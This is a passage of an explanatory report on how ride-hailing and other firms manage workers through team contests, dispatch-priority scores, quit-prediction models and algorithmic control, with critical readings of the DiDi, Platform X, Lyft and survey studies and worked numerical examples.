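A calculation based only on his own revenue would have given 50 yuan, without accounting for how he would probably have earned less without the contest.

This is an estimate of his uplift, because nobody can observe what he would have brought in without the contest. If he normally brings in 330 yuan but his car spent part of the earlier period in a garage, 30 of the 60 yuan are just his return to normal. Such chance events mostly cancel out over thousands of drivers, so the formula works well for a whole contest. They remain in the figure for a single driver, however, and the model learns to predict them along with the real effect.

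That casts doubt on one of the study's main findings. In one model, the best predictor of a driver's gain was how far his earlier revenue fell below his team's average. Ye and colleagues suggest that busy teammates improve the others' performance. But people who have had an unusually bad fortnight tend to recover anyway, and the ranking trial shows how large this recovery can be. In its control group, drivers in the bottom half of their city improved by 782 yuan a week more than those in the top half. Rankings made no detectable difference to that gap, although the trial's paper concludes that laggards benefited most.

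### What the model recommended

The researchers gave the models 555 facts about each case, including the driver's age and past revenue, the make-up of his team, the prizes and the weather. They trained the models on earlier contests and tested them on contests in August 2018. The best model's typical error was about 148 yuan a day, 24.5% lower than the 196 yuan error from assuming that a contest affects everyone equally. This is still very imprecise, because the average effect in these contests would be only about 65 yuan for a typical driver in the Dongguan trial.

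On average, drivers' daily revenue rose by 22% during a contest. This is higher than the 12% in Dongguan, perhaps partly because the 22% includes drivers who had formed their own teams. Those drivers may have been more eager to compete, and DiDi did not randomly assign any of them to a control group.

Contests worked better in cities that were short of drivers, which supports the explanation for Kunming. They also worked better for drivers in their forties and for those who rented their cars from a DiDi partner. Ye and colleagues think middle-aged drivers may be under more financial pressure and those with rented cars may need the prize to cover the rent, though the rented cars may also be in better condition. *Virtual teams in a gig economy* (2022), the published version of the ranking trial, adds an analysis of 149 contests in which drivers' experience and the similarity of teammates were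 also among the main predictors.

Some of the predictors were rules that DiDi could change. Drivers did less when the captain of the top team got an extra bonus, when even the last of five teams got a prize, and when the team's score left out its least productive member. The researchers used a model to simulate three real contests under other combinations of these rules. The best simulated combination increased the average effect by up to 26% over the original design. If the original effect was a 22% rise in revenue, the improved effect would be a rise of about 28%.

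DiDi did not test these redesigned contests on drivers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the factors the model uses to make predictions may not cause the outcomes, and that fewer people might take part if the last-place team got nothing.

There may also have been a good reason to leave out the lowest score. The paper on the ranking trial explains that this lets one driver take a day off without hurting the team. A model that looks only at revenue would count that day as a loss and recommend scrapping the rule. (The paper on the 520 contests argues twice against leaving out the lowest score, though the labels in one of its tables imply the opposite.)

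### Who gained, and by how much?

Drivers in Dongguan kept 81% of their fares, so they received about 28 of the extra 35 yuan. Prizes added an average of 15 yuan, bringing the total to 43 yuan (about $6.50) for 46 minutes' extra work, before fuel. If the extra trips used 10 yuan of fuel, a driver who did the average amount of extra work would clear about 48 yuan after winning 30 yuan, or about 18 yuan after losing.

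DiDi's 19% commission on the extra fares came to less than 7 yuan, so on contest days the prizes cost it more than it gained directly. It may have recovered the difference through drivers' later work or by keeping passengers who would otherwise have waited. Ye and colleagues report that the later contests brought in "platform revenue" of over five times their cost, which suggests they were much more profitable. But if that term meant all fares, and DiDi kept 19% as in Dongguan, the commission would have only just covered the cost.

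None of the three papers set out to measure whether contests were good for drivers. The table shows what each of them recorded.

| Study | Time worked | Revenue | Pay per hour | Fuel, fatigue, accidents | Drivers' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongguan contests | Hours a day | Yes | No | No | Survey, 25% replied |
| Rankings in three cities | Days a week | Yes | No | No | Survey, 15% replied |
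| 520 contests | Only before the contest | Yes | Only a city average | No | No |

The researchers in Dongguan had figures for both pay and hours, so they could easily have reported pay per hour. Fatigue and accidents would have been harder to report. A ten-hour daily limit on driving gave some protection. DiDi's reminders in the ranking trial ended by asking drivers to "drive safely", but they also invited drivers to see who was ahead. An extra 46 minutes matters more after a nine-hour day than after a five-hour one. Because accidents are rare, a trial with 1,750 drivers would probably be too small to detect a slight increase in risk, but DiDi could have looked for one across the thousand or more contests it held in 2018.

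As with bonuses, drivers in the contest may have taken some of their extra trips from other drivers. *The Dual Effects of Team Contest on On-Demand Service* models such contests mathematically and assumes that teams compete for the same pool of demand. In Dongguan, 1,750 drivers could hardly have affected the rest of the 480,000 registered. The loss to other drivers would be larger in a city where most regular drivers join and nearly every passenger already gets a ride.

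DiDi at least partly funded all three studies, as *Putting Teams into the Gig Economy* and *Virtual teams in a gig economy* acknowledge, and some of its staff were co-authors. This may help explain why revenue was the main outcome, though it does not make the revenue figures wrong.

### Did the drivers like it?

In the Dongguan survey, 88% of drivers who replied liked the contest, and 70% said they had made friends. In the ranking trial, 64% of respondents who had seen rankings said that keeping up the team made them feel less lonely. These answers fit DiDi's pitch, which invited drivers to "say goodbye to the lonely driving work on your own".

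Most drivers did not answer, however, and winners were more likely to reply than losers. Some of those who did reply may not have read the questions carefully. In the ranking trial, 74% rated their sense of belonging to their team as very strong, but 41% also strongly agreed that they did not believe they were part of it, so at least 14% of respondents gave both answers. About 79% of drivers in Dongguan wanted their team to last, while 80% in the later survey preferred a temporary one. Either drivers in the two trials had opposite preferences or the answer labels were swapped by mistake.

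The surveys are reasonable evidence that many drivers enjoyed the contests. But they are too unreliable to show how much the contests met a need for relatedness, or whether drivers who disliked the contests felt pressured to keep going.

### When the boss invents the game

DiDi's drivers chose to sign up, but in *Mandatory Fun* (2013), Mollick and Rothbard studied what happens when managers impose a game on their staff. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the experiment took place at a start-up that sold discounted deals from local businesses. The researchers emailed 448 salespeople, whose average age was 25, and divided them into three groups for 18 days. One group played a basketball game created by professional designers, another saw a plain leaderboard on a big screen, and the third had neither.

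In the game, closing a deal with a customer who had contacted the company counted as a layup, and closing one from a cold call counted as a jump shot. Random daily bonuses helped trailing teams catch up. The winners got champagne but no money.

The game made people feel better about work if they consented to it and worse if they did not. It did not make anyone sell more, and those who did not consent did slightly worse. Mollick suggested that the staff may already have been highly motivated. A company that looked only at average mood could miss that the game pleased some staff and annoyed others.

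According to Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work*, the researchers measured consent by asking whether people had followed the game closely, understood the rules and thought it fair. Someone could therefore count as consenting and still resent having to play. The researchers also could not control who consented. Staff who already liked the company may have been more willing to follow its game, so their attitude to work could explain both their consent and their good mood.

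A follow-up experiment with about 150 students addressed part of this problem. They all had to play a game but could choose between an orcs-and-wizards theme and a farming theme, both with the same rules. The researchers gave some students the theme they had rejected, and those students reported paying less attention. Getting the theme they wanted helped people accept the game. This is a little worrying because the students still had no choice about playing, and a company could use the same trick to make an unwelcome contest feel voluntary.

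### Badges, leaderboards and automated rewards

Other experiments suggest that people can enjoy a task more without performing better. *Gamification Box* (2026) tested automated, personalised rewards on 118 people who were memorising syllables, which was a short task rather than a job. Those who received rewards rated the task as more fun (3.90 on average, against 3.45) but did not remember significantly more.

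Results from longer projects are more encouraging. The magazine's report on a gamification conference describes a two-year study in which badges increased activity at an e-commerce firm. It also quotes the psychologist Richard Landers, who found that a leaderboard got employees to spend more time on an online course, and that they learned more as a result. The leaderboard rewarded time and effort. Extra time spent learning can build a lasting skill, which an extra hour of driving usually does not. *Power and Pitfalls of Gamification* also contrasts the failure of mandatory fun with Jana Gallus's successful experiment with awards on Wikipedia.

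The type of job probably also matters. DiDi's drivers are paid by the trip and choose their hours, so a contest can raise their revenue by keeping them on the road longer. The salespeople could not get more customers as easily by staying late. The strategy+business article *Are we having fun at work yet* summarises interviews at two European telemarketing firms, where many employees were annoyed or anxious about having to take part in games.

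### Support or pressure?

The Dongguan contest does fairly well on the four working questions. Drivers knew the rules and the prizes, and the contest would probably have worked just as well if DiDi had told them it wanted longer hours. DiDi did not say how it had chosen the teams, but drivers from the same province could guess from each other's accents. Drivers kept the money, and they would not lose the friends they had made if they left DiDi. The app had no team chat, so they used phone calls and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and some told interviewers that they went on meeting afterwards.

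The contest also left time for rest, with a day off after each contest day. Signing up in advance is better evidence that a driver endorses a goal than tapping "continue" late at night, especially since about 90% of those invited did not sign up.

Contests can draw people into working more than they would like. DiDi matched drivers with similar records, so each had a roughly even chance of winning, and that chance stayed the same if both worked an extra 46 minutes. They could have split the same prize money without the extra driving, but a driver who slowed down alone would have been less likely to win. Drivers do earn fares from the extra trips, but some may have been working only to keep up with an opponent who was doing the same.

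Consent was weaker in the ranking trial. Drivers had signed up for a week-long contest with a cash prize. DiDi then kept their teams going for three more weeks without prizes, and announced the extension on the day it began. It sent drivers reminders every evening and let those in the ranking groups see how they compared with others. Drivers could ignore the reminders, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be ranked. About 20% of survey respondents said the ranking was meaningless without money.

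Optimising the contests makes them harder to defend. If the model is right about rented cars, a contest works best on drivers who owe rent on their cars. A company that used this to decide where to hold contests would be relying on those drivers' financial pressure, even if every rule was public. Telling drivers about it might not weaken the contest at all, because they would still need the money.

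A company could keep the friendships and change what the teams compete for. *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* describes a trial that randomly assigned teams of junior doctors each week to compete or not, and chose at random whether they competed on steps walked or minutes slept. DiDi could score teams on revenue per hour, or stop counting trips after eight hours. If drivers still talked to their teammates and came back the next month, that would show the contest can have these effects without longer working days.

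## Company records: dispatch priority and predictions of who will quit

Drivers can't opt out of the software that assigns orders, as they can with contests. A company can reward drivers for working the hours it wants by giving them orders first, without offering a prize or changing anyone's rate of pay. Economists have studied this practice using records of millions of trips. These records measure earnings and hours well but contain nothing about fatigue or enjoyment, so economists have to use a model to estimate drivers' welfare.

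### Thirty days of points

Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a large Asian ride-hailing company that they call Platform X to keep its name confidential. When a passenger asks for a ride, Platform X looks for drivers within about three kilometres and gives priority to those with higher scores. Drivers earn points for the hours they spend carrying passengers, and an hour earns more points at certain times of day, which in 2018 were 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. and from 7 p.m. through the night. A driver's score is the sum of her points over the previous thirty days.

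Suppose two drivers are waiting on the same street at 7 a.m. On 20 of the past 30 days, one drove from 4 to 10 a.m. and the other drove from 7 to 10 a.m. If each hour before 7 earns two points and each later hour earns one, the early starter has (3 × 2 + 3 × 1) × 20 = 180 points and the other has 3 × 20 = 60. Orders arrive at 7:00, 7:10 and 7:40, and each takes 20 minutes and pays the driver $3. The early starter gets the first and third orders because both drivers are free and she has more points. The other driver gets the second because the early starter is busy. She makes $6 in the hour and he makes $3, although they charge the same fares and may drive equally well. If the company tossed a coin whenever both were free, each would average $4.50.

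The company discloses all of this in the app, which shows drivers the formula, their current score, the share of the city's drivers they outscore, and a line explaining that a higher score brings higher priority. Drivers work the favoured hours because they know about the score, so the tactic passes the test of whether it would survive disclosure.

It does worse at keeping rest as easy as before. A driver who earns eight points every day has a score of 240 over the thirty-day window. If she takes ten days off, her score falls to 160. It stays there for her first 20 days back, because each new day of work only replaces an earlier one in the window. She needs 30 straight days of work to get back to 240.

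### Paying for night work with morning orders

Platform X needs drivers at hours when many would rather not work. It could pay more at those hours, but then it would have to raise fares or accept less income. The score lets it instead reward a night shift with better orders at another time, when drivers seeking work outnumber passengers.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented market that has one easy hour and one hard hour. Without priority, the company charges 6.67 for a ride in the hard hour and pays the driver 3.33. With priority, it charges 5 and pays 2.50, and more drivers work that hour. Some of them value their time at more than 2.50, but they work the hard hour because doing so secures them orders in the easy one.

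Economists measure gains like these as surplus. A driver's surplus is what she gets minus the least she would have accepted, and a passenger's is what the ride was worth to him minus what he paid. Over the two hours, priority raises the company's profit from 23.6 to 25 and passengers' surplus from 18.1 to 25, while drivers' surplus falls from 18.1 to 12.5.

The company could get the same result by giving drivers who work the hard hours a larger share of each fare. Nick Buchholz (2024), in a discussion also titled *Driving the Drivers*, asked why it would use assignments instead. He suggested that assignments are more opaque than prices and may do more to keep drivers working, for instance when the company gives a long trip to someone who might otherwise go home. These are conjectures, but the first is plausible even though the formula is public, because the app shows drivers how many points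 an hour earns, whereas with a bonus they would know how much money it earns.

### An 8% gap in hourly earnings

To find out what dispatch priority was worth, Chen and colleagues obtained records of every ride-hailing trip completed in December 2018 in a city of about 11 million people. They analysed about 4.2 million hours of work by 40,104 Platform X drivers on 21 weekdays.

The researchers could not see the drivers' actual scores, so they sorted drivers by schedule. Committed drivers had worked at least two consecutive favoured hours on at least eight of the 21 days, and everyone else counted as flexible. The paper calls committed drivers "high-performing", which refers to their hours, not the quality of their driving. Committed drivers made up 59% of drivers and worked an average of 159 hours that month, compared with 26 for flexible drivers.

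Chen and colleagues compared drivers working in the same hour and found that committed drivers brought in about 8% more before commission and fuel, or roughly $8 an hour compared with $7.40. They received 7% more orders and spent about two minutes less per hour waiting for one. Their passengers were slightly less likely to cancel.

The differences in skill that Chen and colleagues measured explain little of the gap between committed and flexible drivers. To check whether committed drivers picked better places to work, they compared drivers in the same square kilometre and the same quarter of an hour, which barely changed the gap. Committed drivers drove 0.5% faster, enough to explain about a sixteenth of the difference. They also cancelled orders less often than flexible drivers did, so the gap did not come from cancelling bad orders to wait for good ones. The study did not compare drivers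 with equal experience, however, so some differences in skill could remain.

The study's way of counting hours may exaggerate the gap. For most of the day, it counts a driver as working a full hour if she is active for at least ten minutes of it, and it counts the minutes she was not driving as idle. A driver who logs on at 7:40 will seem to have had a poor hour. Flexible drivers work shorter shifts, so more of their hours are probably partial. When Chen and colleagues looked only at drivers who had also been working the hour before, the gap fell by about 30%, to roughly 6%.

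It is also unclear how much the score rewards long hours as such. A driver who worked 172 hours in the month earned less than 1% more per hour than one who worked 27, while a driver who spent 72% of her time in favoured hours earned 6.4% more than one who spent 55%. The small effect of total hours is odd, because a score that adds up points should reward them too. Perhaps extra points stop mattering once a driver is ahead of most of her rivals.

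Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that the score itself matters. They estimated each driver's score from the first three weeks of the month and compared it with her earnings in the last week. The typical difference in score between committed and flexible drivers predicted almost the same earnings gap as before. This makes it less likely that drivers were working more only because they were having a good month. It is credible that the gap is 6 to 8% and comes mainly from how the company assigns orders, but without the real scores nobody can say exactly how much of it they cause.

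### Estimating a market without the score

The gap doesn't show whether drivers would be better off without the score, because removing it would change when people drive and what passengers pay. Chen and colleagues built a model of the market to estimate those changes. In a given hour, the average driver earns

committed: (1 − r) × F × s / N₁

flexible: (1 − r) × F × (1 − s) / N₂

where F is the total passengers pay, r is the company's commission, s is the share of orders that go to committed drivers, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of committed and flexible drivers at work. Suppose passengers pay $1,000, the company keeps 20%, and ten drivers of each kind are working. If committed drivers get 52% of the orders, they earn $41.60 each and flexible drivers earn $38.40. That slight tilt is enough to produce an 8% gap. If the company assigned orders at random, everyone would average $40.

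In the model, a driver works in a given hour if the pay, plus the advantage of already being on the road for the next hour, is worth more to her than other uses of the time. Chen and colleagues inferred the value of those other uses from when people drove. For a typical driver, it ranged from about $4 an hour in the morning to $11 late at night. Starting work after a break was a burden equal to losing about two and a half hours of time, which would explain why drivers tend to work in long blocks. They also estimated that a 1% rise in fares reduces the amount of travel passengers buy by about 1.2%.

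They then removed priority from the model and let the drivers choose their hours again, first with fares unchanged and then with the company free to reset them. The table shows how each outcome would change.

| Outcome | Fares unchanged | Company resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | 0 | +7.79% |
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Passengers' surplus | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Surplus of all drivers | +0.14% | +0.49% |
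| Drivers who stay committed | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Drivers who stay flexible | +0.69% | +0.99% |
| Drivers who switch to flexible hours | +3.51% | +3.81% |
| Share of drivers who are committed | −11.5 points | −10.0 points |

With fares unchanged, too few people would drive at midday and in the late afternoon, and the company would lose revenue because it could not serve everyone. Higher fares would fix most of that by attracting drivers and putting off some passengers. Drivers as a group would gain slightly, mostly because about one in ten could give up a schedule they kept only to get priority. Chen and colleagues' later conference slides show that these drivers would gain 3.81% if fares rose by 7.79%. The study's abstract mentions the same fare rise alongside a 3.51% gain, but that figure does not correspond to the higher fares.

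The percentages for drivers look tiny partly because the total includes the value of the time they spend not driving. If a driver's time is worth about $8 an hour, 24 hours a day, a 0.49% gain is about a dollar a day. That is small, but it would be worth having for someone who earns about $8 an hour before commission and fuel.

The model divides drivers by the time of day they prefer to work. Most groups would gain from removing the score. With fares unchanged, drivers who find it easy to work at midday or in the early evening would most clearly lose, because they currently earn extra for a schedule they would choose anyway. Once fares rose, those groups would roughly break even.

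Chen and colleagues conclude that young, local and male drivers would benefit most, while drivers from elsewhere would tend to lose because more of them work committed schedules. The evidence on sex and age is thin. Women make up 3.5% of both the flexible drivers and the committed drivers who work only days, and the groups' average ages differ by about two years.

### What the estimates rest on

How strongly passengers respond to fares is uncertain. Based on the reported standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in travel after a 1% rise in fares is 0.1% to 2.3%. When Chen and colleagues assumed passengers were up to 30% more sensitive than in their main estimate, the company's revenue gain from using the score rose from 1.4% to 2.9%, and the drivers' loss shrank from 0.49% to 0.32%. The identical figures for revenue and passengers' surplus are less informative than they look,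 because the demand formula makes one a fixed multiple of the other.

The model also makes a more basic assumption, that the company can change fares but always keeps 20% of them, so it can't pay a bonus for night shifts out of its own share. A real company that could no longer use its score would probably try such a bonus. Buchholz's comparison implies that it could even restore the same gap in earnings by varying its commission. The 7.79% rise in fares is therefore best read as the effect of removing the score without letting the company replace it.

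The model covers a single day, and drivers decide each morning whether to commit. Chen and colleagues defend this by pointing out that committed drivers keep stable routines. But the model leaves out the penalty for a ten-day holiday, which may be the most restrictive feature of the real score. It also assumes a fixed pool of potential drivers, so it cannot show whether priority keeps people with the company longer. The model accounts for fatigue only if it already affects when drivers choose to work, and a driver who regularly starts at 4 a.m. may underestimate the effect on her health.

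All these figures come from the February 2024 version of the study. A curriculum vitae from March lists a 2026 version, and the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* has asked for revisions (Chen, 2026), so the estimates may change.

### Other ways to share out orders

Priority can also reward good service. *More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025) examined a Chinese cargo platform where drivers apply for each delivery and software picks one. The software favours drivers with good ratings and behaviour scores, but also those with longer tenure and more completed orders. High-scoring drivers earned about 15% more per hour than low-scoring ones working at the same time.

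In Chen and Sun's preliminary estimates, choosing applicants at random would reduce high-scoring drivers' surplus by 2.4%, raise the others' by about 2%, and reduce the platform's commission by 3.5%. Customers would also lose, because they reject low-scoring drivers more often. But giving high-scoring drivers too much priority would hurt the company too. Low-scoring drivers would get so little work that they stopped turning up, and the company would lose more from the shortage than it gained from better service. The company therefore has a reason to keep giving low-scoring drivers some work, but only while it needs them. A newcomer cannot gain tenure by driving well, and an experienced driver who moves to a rival may have to start again.

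Lyft's matching system uses information about drivers very differently. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the American ride-hailing company estimates what an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to make $300 and another makes $150, the estimate for that place and time is $225. Leaving aside cancellations and a small discount for time, the system values a trip as

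value of trip = fare + expected earnings at the destination − expected earnings here

Suppose a driver can expect to earn $100 from her current location. A $20 trip to a quiet suburb, where she could expect to earn $70 afterwards, has a value of −$10. A $12 trip to a busy station, where she could expect $105, has a value of $17. Software that ranked trips by fare alone would send her to the suburb. Lyft's system searches for the set of matches with the highest total value, and it updates its estimates as trips come in.

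As Azagirre and colleagues describe it, this calculation depends on a driver's location and what is happening nearby, not on how many hours she worked last month. It makes better use of drivers' time without making them earn priority first. In 2021 Lyft tested the system across its regions by switching it on and off for several hours at a time. With it on, the share of ride requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and passengers cancelled 3% less often. Lyft estimated that the system would add more than $30 million a year in revenue.

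Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all current or former Lyft staff, say drivers benefited too. That is likely, since drivers who spend less time empty can carry more passengers. But the published results do not include drivers' pay, hours or retention, and they say some of the savings went into lower prices for passengers. Because the test changed every few hours, it also could not show whether drivers stayed with Lyft longer.

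*The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* gives more direct evidence that efficient assignment can raise drivers' income. It reports that switching from letting drivers choose their trips to assigning trips by software increased their earnings, because they spent less time searching for good ones. According to the study, however, drivers may feel they have lost control. Kyung's riders earned more per kilometre when they had some choice, but they chose from a short recommended list, which may have spared them most of the searching.

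### Predicting the end of a shift

A company that knows when its drivers usually work can also try to predict when they will stop. The model that Xu and colleagues built for Toronto treats each wait for an order as a separate event. A wait ends either when the driver logs off, which is the outcome the model predicts, or when an order arrives, in which case the records show only that she had not given up yet. Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can use both kinds of wait. Leaving out the waits that ended in an order would make drivers look much less patient than they are.

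A standard model that used the driver's circumstances, such as the time, the weather, her location and her earnings so far, ranked pairs of waits correctly 61% of the time. Adding a number for each driver's general tendency to log off raised this to 69%, and the full model, which also used her previous 20 waits, reached 72%. Once the model had those recent waits, though, the number for her general tendency made little difference, and the paper's comparisons give conflicting results on whether it helped at all.

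Logging off is different from quitting. A driver with a high risk of logging off at 11 p.m. may have worked for the same company every evening for years and just be finishing for the night. The Toronto data cover ten weeks, and the model does not predict who would still be driving a year later. Its accuracy also fell for longer waits, which suggests that predictions about the next year would need different information.

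A driver with a low risk of logging off may still be struggling. Xu and colleagues cite research that found drivers in financial difficulty often keep working when they are tired or feel unsafe, while more financially secure drivers go home. If a company used the model to find its most contented drivers, it could instead pick out those who most needed the money.

### False alarms in the office

Office systems try to predict who will resign over the coming months. They typically compare current staff with people who left, using records such as pay, time since the last promotion and changes of manager, and give each person a score. In 2019 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, told CNBC that the company's system could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were about to leave and had saved nearly $300 million in retention costs. Both figures are IBM's own claims, and the accuracy figure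 means little without the number of employees who left and the number the system flagged by mistake.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 will leave in the next year. Its system correctly flags 80% of those who will leave and wrongly flags 10% of those who will stay.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leave | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Will stay | 90 | 810 | 900 |
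| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. Wrong flags outnumber correct ones because nine times as many people stay as leave. If only 50 people were going to leave, the same system would flag 40 of them and 95 stayers, and 30% of its flags would be correct.

The system classifies 890 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 89%. A system that never flagged anyone would score 90%, because 900 of them stay. The flags are still useful, since a flagged person is about 20 times as likely to leave as an unflagged one. A company can use them to decide where to look for problems, but a manager who assumes that a flagged person will leave will be wrong more than half the time.

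### Whom an offer would keep

Even a perfect prediction of who will leave would not show whom the company could persuade to stay. That depends on uplift:

uplift = chance of staying with the offer − chance of staying without it

Suppose the company can give some of its staff €2,000, and these four people have different reasons for staying or going.

| Employee | Risk of leaving without the offer | Chance of staying without it | Chance of staying with it | Uplift |
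|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a place at medical school | 95% | 5% | 6% | +1 point |
| Is weighing up a similar job nearby | 40% | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Is happy and settled | 3% | 97% | 98% | +1 point |
| Has not thought about leaving, and starts to wonder why the company is worried | 15% | 85% | 80% | −5 points |

A company that ranked these employees by their risk of quitting would give the money to the future doctor, who will almost certainly leave anyway. Making the offer to 100 people like her would cost €200,000 and keep one more of them. Spending the same amount on 100 people who were considering a similar job would keep 25 more, at €8,000 each. Offers to people like the last employee would cause some of them to quit.

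A company can estimate uplift by making the offer to a random half of a group. If 170 of 200 people with the offer stay and 120 of 200 without it stay, the estimated uplift is 25 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 17 to 33. At the same rates with only 20 people in each half, the interval would be about −2 to 52, so the company could not be sure that the offer helped. DiDi had half a million drivers for its contest model and still could not predict individual responses precisely. A firm with 1,000 staff can estimate the effect of an offer on a large group, but its estimate for any one employee will be mostly guesswork.

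Galaxy Zoo's timed messages and the algorithm's task assignments in the earphone factory trial both relied on predictions of who would stay. The messages did not keep volunteers for longer. An office trial could split teams into three groups and make the same offer in each. The offer would go to the people at highest risk of quitting in the first group, to those whose chance of staying it is estimated to increase most in the second, and to people chosen at random in the third. The trial should also record pay and job satisfaction.

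### What an employer can do with the score

The most constructive use of a quit score is to find problems that many of the flagged staff share, which hardly requires individual names. If most of them work night shifts or report to the same manager, the company can change the shifts or talk to the manager. The 90 people flagged by mistake would then also get better working conditions, and they wouldn't come under unwarranted suspicion.

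Lyft is an example of a company improving the job for everyone. In February 2024 it began guaranteeing drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay and showing them the estimated earnings from each ride in advance. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses the gradual rollout across cities to estimate the effects from more than 47 million rides. Drivers worked longer hours and earned more per hour and per trip, and the effects were stronger for those who had earned less before or had less predictable incomes. Because the guarantee and the information arrived together, it is hard to tell which mattered more. Li and colleagues also found signs that drivers used the information strategically. A company might dislike that, but it is part of why the information is valuable to drivers.

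A cheaper approach is to pay only those who might otherwise leave. Suppose two equally good employees earn the same salary. One has been talking to recruiters, and the other looks after a sick parent and can't move. A raise would make the first much more likely to stay but hardly affect the second, so a system that maximised retention per euro would give the first a raise and the second nothing, year after year. Buchholz describes a similar source of power on platforms, which can learn how much pay makes work worthwhile for each driver by watching her decisions repeatedly. The records used to identify who needs a bonus can also identify who will work without one.

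Employers have long made counter-offers to people with other options, and those people can at least negotiate. The carer can't negotiate when her score is hidden, because she doesn't know that the company has counted her circumstances against her. If the company told its staff how it chose whom to pay, the scheme might also stop working, since everyone would have a reason to seem likely to quit.

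An employer may also decide that training or promoting a flagged person would be a waste, which can make the prediction come true. Suppose the company in the example passes over all 170 flagged employees, and 30 of the 90 who would have stayed leave as a result. Then 110 of the 170 flags will have been right, or 65% instead of 47%. The system will seem more accurate, but only because the company drove people out, and its next version will learn from their departures. Even where the law limits automated decisions, a manager who has seen a flag can quietly choose someone else for a course. To detect the damage, a company could hide the flags from the managers of a random half of its staff, then compare the rates of training, promotion and departure among flagged people in each half.

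## Surveys and interviews on workers' motivation and well-being

A quit score may not show why a worker is likely to leave, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Psychologists have surveyed gig workers about their needs, their distress and their wish to leave. Public bodies have asked tens of thousands of other workers about stress and working conditions. Most of the answers suggest that management by software harms workers in some ways. But in one survey, delivery riders who felt more controlled by an algorithm were less inclined to leave, which could have several very different explanations.

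### More competence, less autonomy and relatedness

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 431 ride-hailing drivers in China in four waves for *Linking perceived algorithmic management and app-workers' prosocial service behaviors*. Drivers who reported more algorithmic management felt more competent, but less autonomous and less connected to other people. Self-determination theory predicts these losses, but under the theory, algorithmic management could either raise or lower workers' sense of competence. For these drivers, it seems to have helped more than it harmed that sense of competence.

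The researchers also asked whether drivers went out of their way to help others. Algorithmic management had no significant overall effect on this through drivers' needs and their engagement with the work. This could be because competence raises helpfulness while isolation and lack of choice lower it. A company that tracked only helpfulness could wrongly conclude that the software didn't affect its drivers.

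Among drivers who found the algorithm transparent, its link with competence was stronger, and its links with lower autonomy and lower relatedness were weaker. Suppose a driver's service score falls from 92 to 88. If the app shows only the new score, she learns that she is doing worse but not why. If it also shows that she lost two points for each of two cancelled trips, and that the cancellations will stop counting after 30 days, she knows what to change. She can also decide that she would rather lose two points than take a trip across the city, which gives her back some autonomy. The benefit for relatedness is harder to explain, though drivers may resent each other less if they can see why a colleague got an order.

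These are drivers' own descriptions of the system, and a driver who is doing well may call the rules clear because she has never had to dispute them. A company could test the effect of transparency directly by explaining the score to a random half of its drivers.

### Riders who felt more controlled were less inclined to leave

*The Impact of Perceived Algorithmic Control on Gig Workers' Turnover Intention* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 190 food-delivery riders in China, 71% of them full-time. In the first questionnaire, riders rated how much the algorithm guided, tracked and constrained their work, how useful it was, and how much time pressure they felt. One to two weeks later, they said whether the platform had kept its promises and whether they had thought about leaving.

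The correlation between perceived control and turnover intention (a stated wish to leave) was −0.42. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 36% of riders who felt more controlled than average had an above-average wish to leave, compared with 64% of those who felt less controlled. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.53 to −0.30, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

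Wu and colleagues warn that the finding "does not mean that algorithmic control itself has supportive attributes". They interpret it as riders adapting to constraints they cannot change. They argue that gig workers who stay are not necessarily satisfied or better off, and that leaving is not always a bad outcome. They also advise platforms not to design algorithms mainly to reduce turnover. But elsewhere they describe perceived control as inhibiting riders' wish to leave, a causal claim that their data cannot support.

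### Why control might go with staying

The control may simply be useful to riders. An algorithm that finds nearby orders, plans routes and shows what each delivery pays can save them time and worry. Riders who felt more controlled found the algorithm more useful (a correlation of 0.55), and those who found it useful were less inclined to leave (−0.45). Time pressure weakened this pattern. The estimated effect of control on turnover intention through usefulness was −0.42 for riders under little time pressure and −0.15, possibly zero, for those under a lot. A countdown can make a helpful route feel like another demand, so this difference fits the idea that the control has a real benefit.

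But the questionnaire may have measured approval as much as control. One of its statements about control was "The algorithm intelligently allocates my work tasks". A rider who disliked the app would hardly agree with that, however tightly it controlled her. The correlations in the paper also suggest a problem. Riders who thought the platform had broken its promises were much more inclined to leave (0.76), and riders who felt more controlled were less likely to think so (−0.425). Once one accounts for that belief, the link between control and leaving shrinks from −0.42 to

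(−0.422 + 0.425 × 0.757) / (1 − 0.425²) ≈ −0.12

About 70% of the link therefore overlaps with trust in the platform. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that control works through trust, because consistent rules convince riders that the platform keeps its promises. The same figures would also appear if contented riders answered every question favourably.

A lack of alternatives could also explain the link. A man who supports his family by riding ten hours a day sees many of the algorithm's targets and countdowns, and he may depend too much on the income to consider leaving. A student who rides two evenings a week sees far fewer of them and expects to quit after her exams. The researchers recorded riders' sex, age, education and type of work, but not their savings, debts or other job offers. They also asked whether riders had seriously considered leaving on several occasions since joining.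 Newcomers have had less time to do that and may still be impressed by the app.

Finally, the riders who most disliked being controlled may have left before the survey. In a hypothetical example, 100 riders start under tight control and 100 under loose control.

| | Tight control | Loose control |
|---|---|---|
| Start the job | 100 | 100 |
| Come to dislike it | 60 | 30 |
| Leave before the survey | 50 | 5 |
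| Still there to answer | 50 | 95 |
| Of those, want to leave | 10 (20%) | 25 (26%) |

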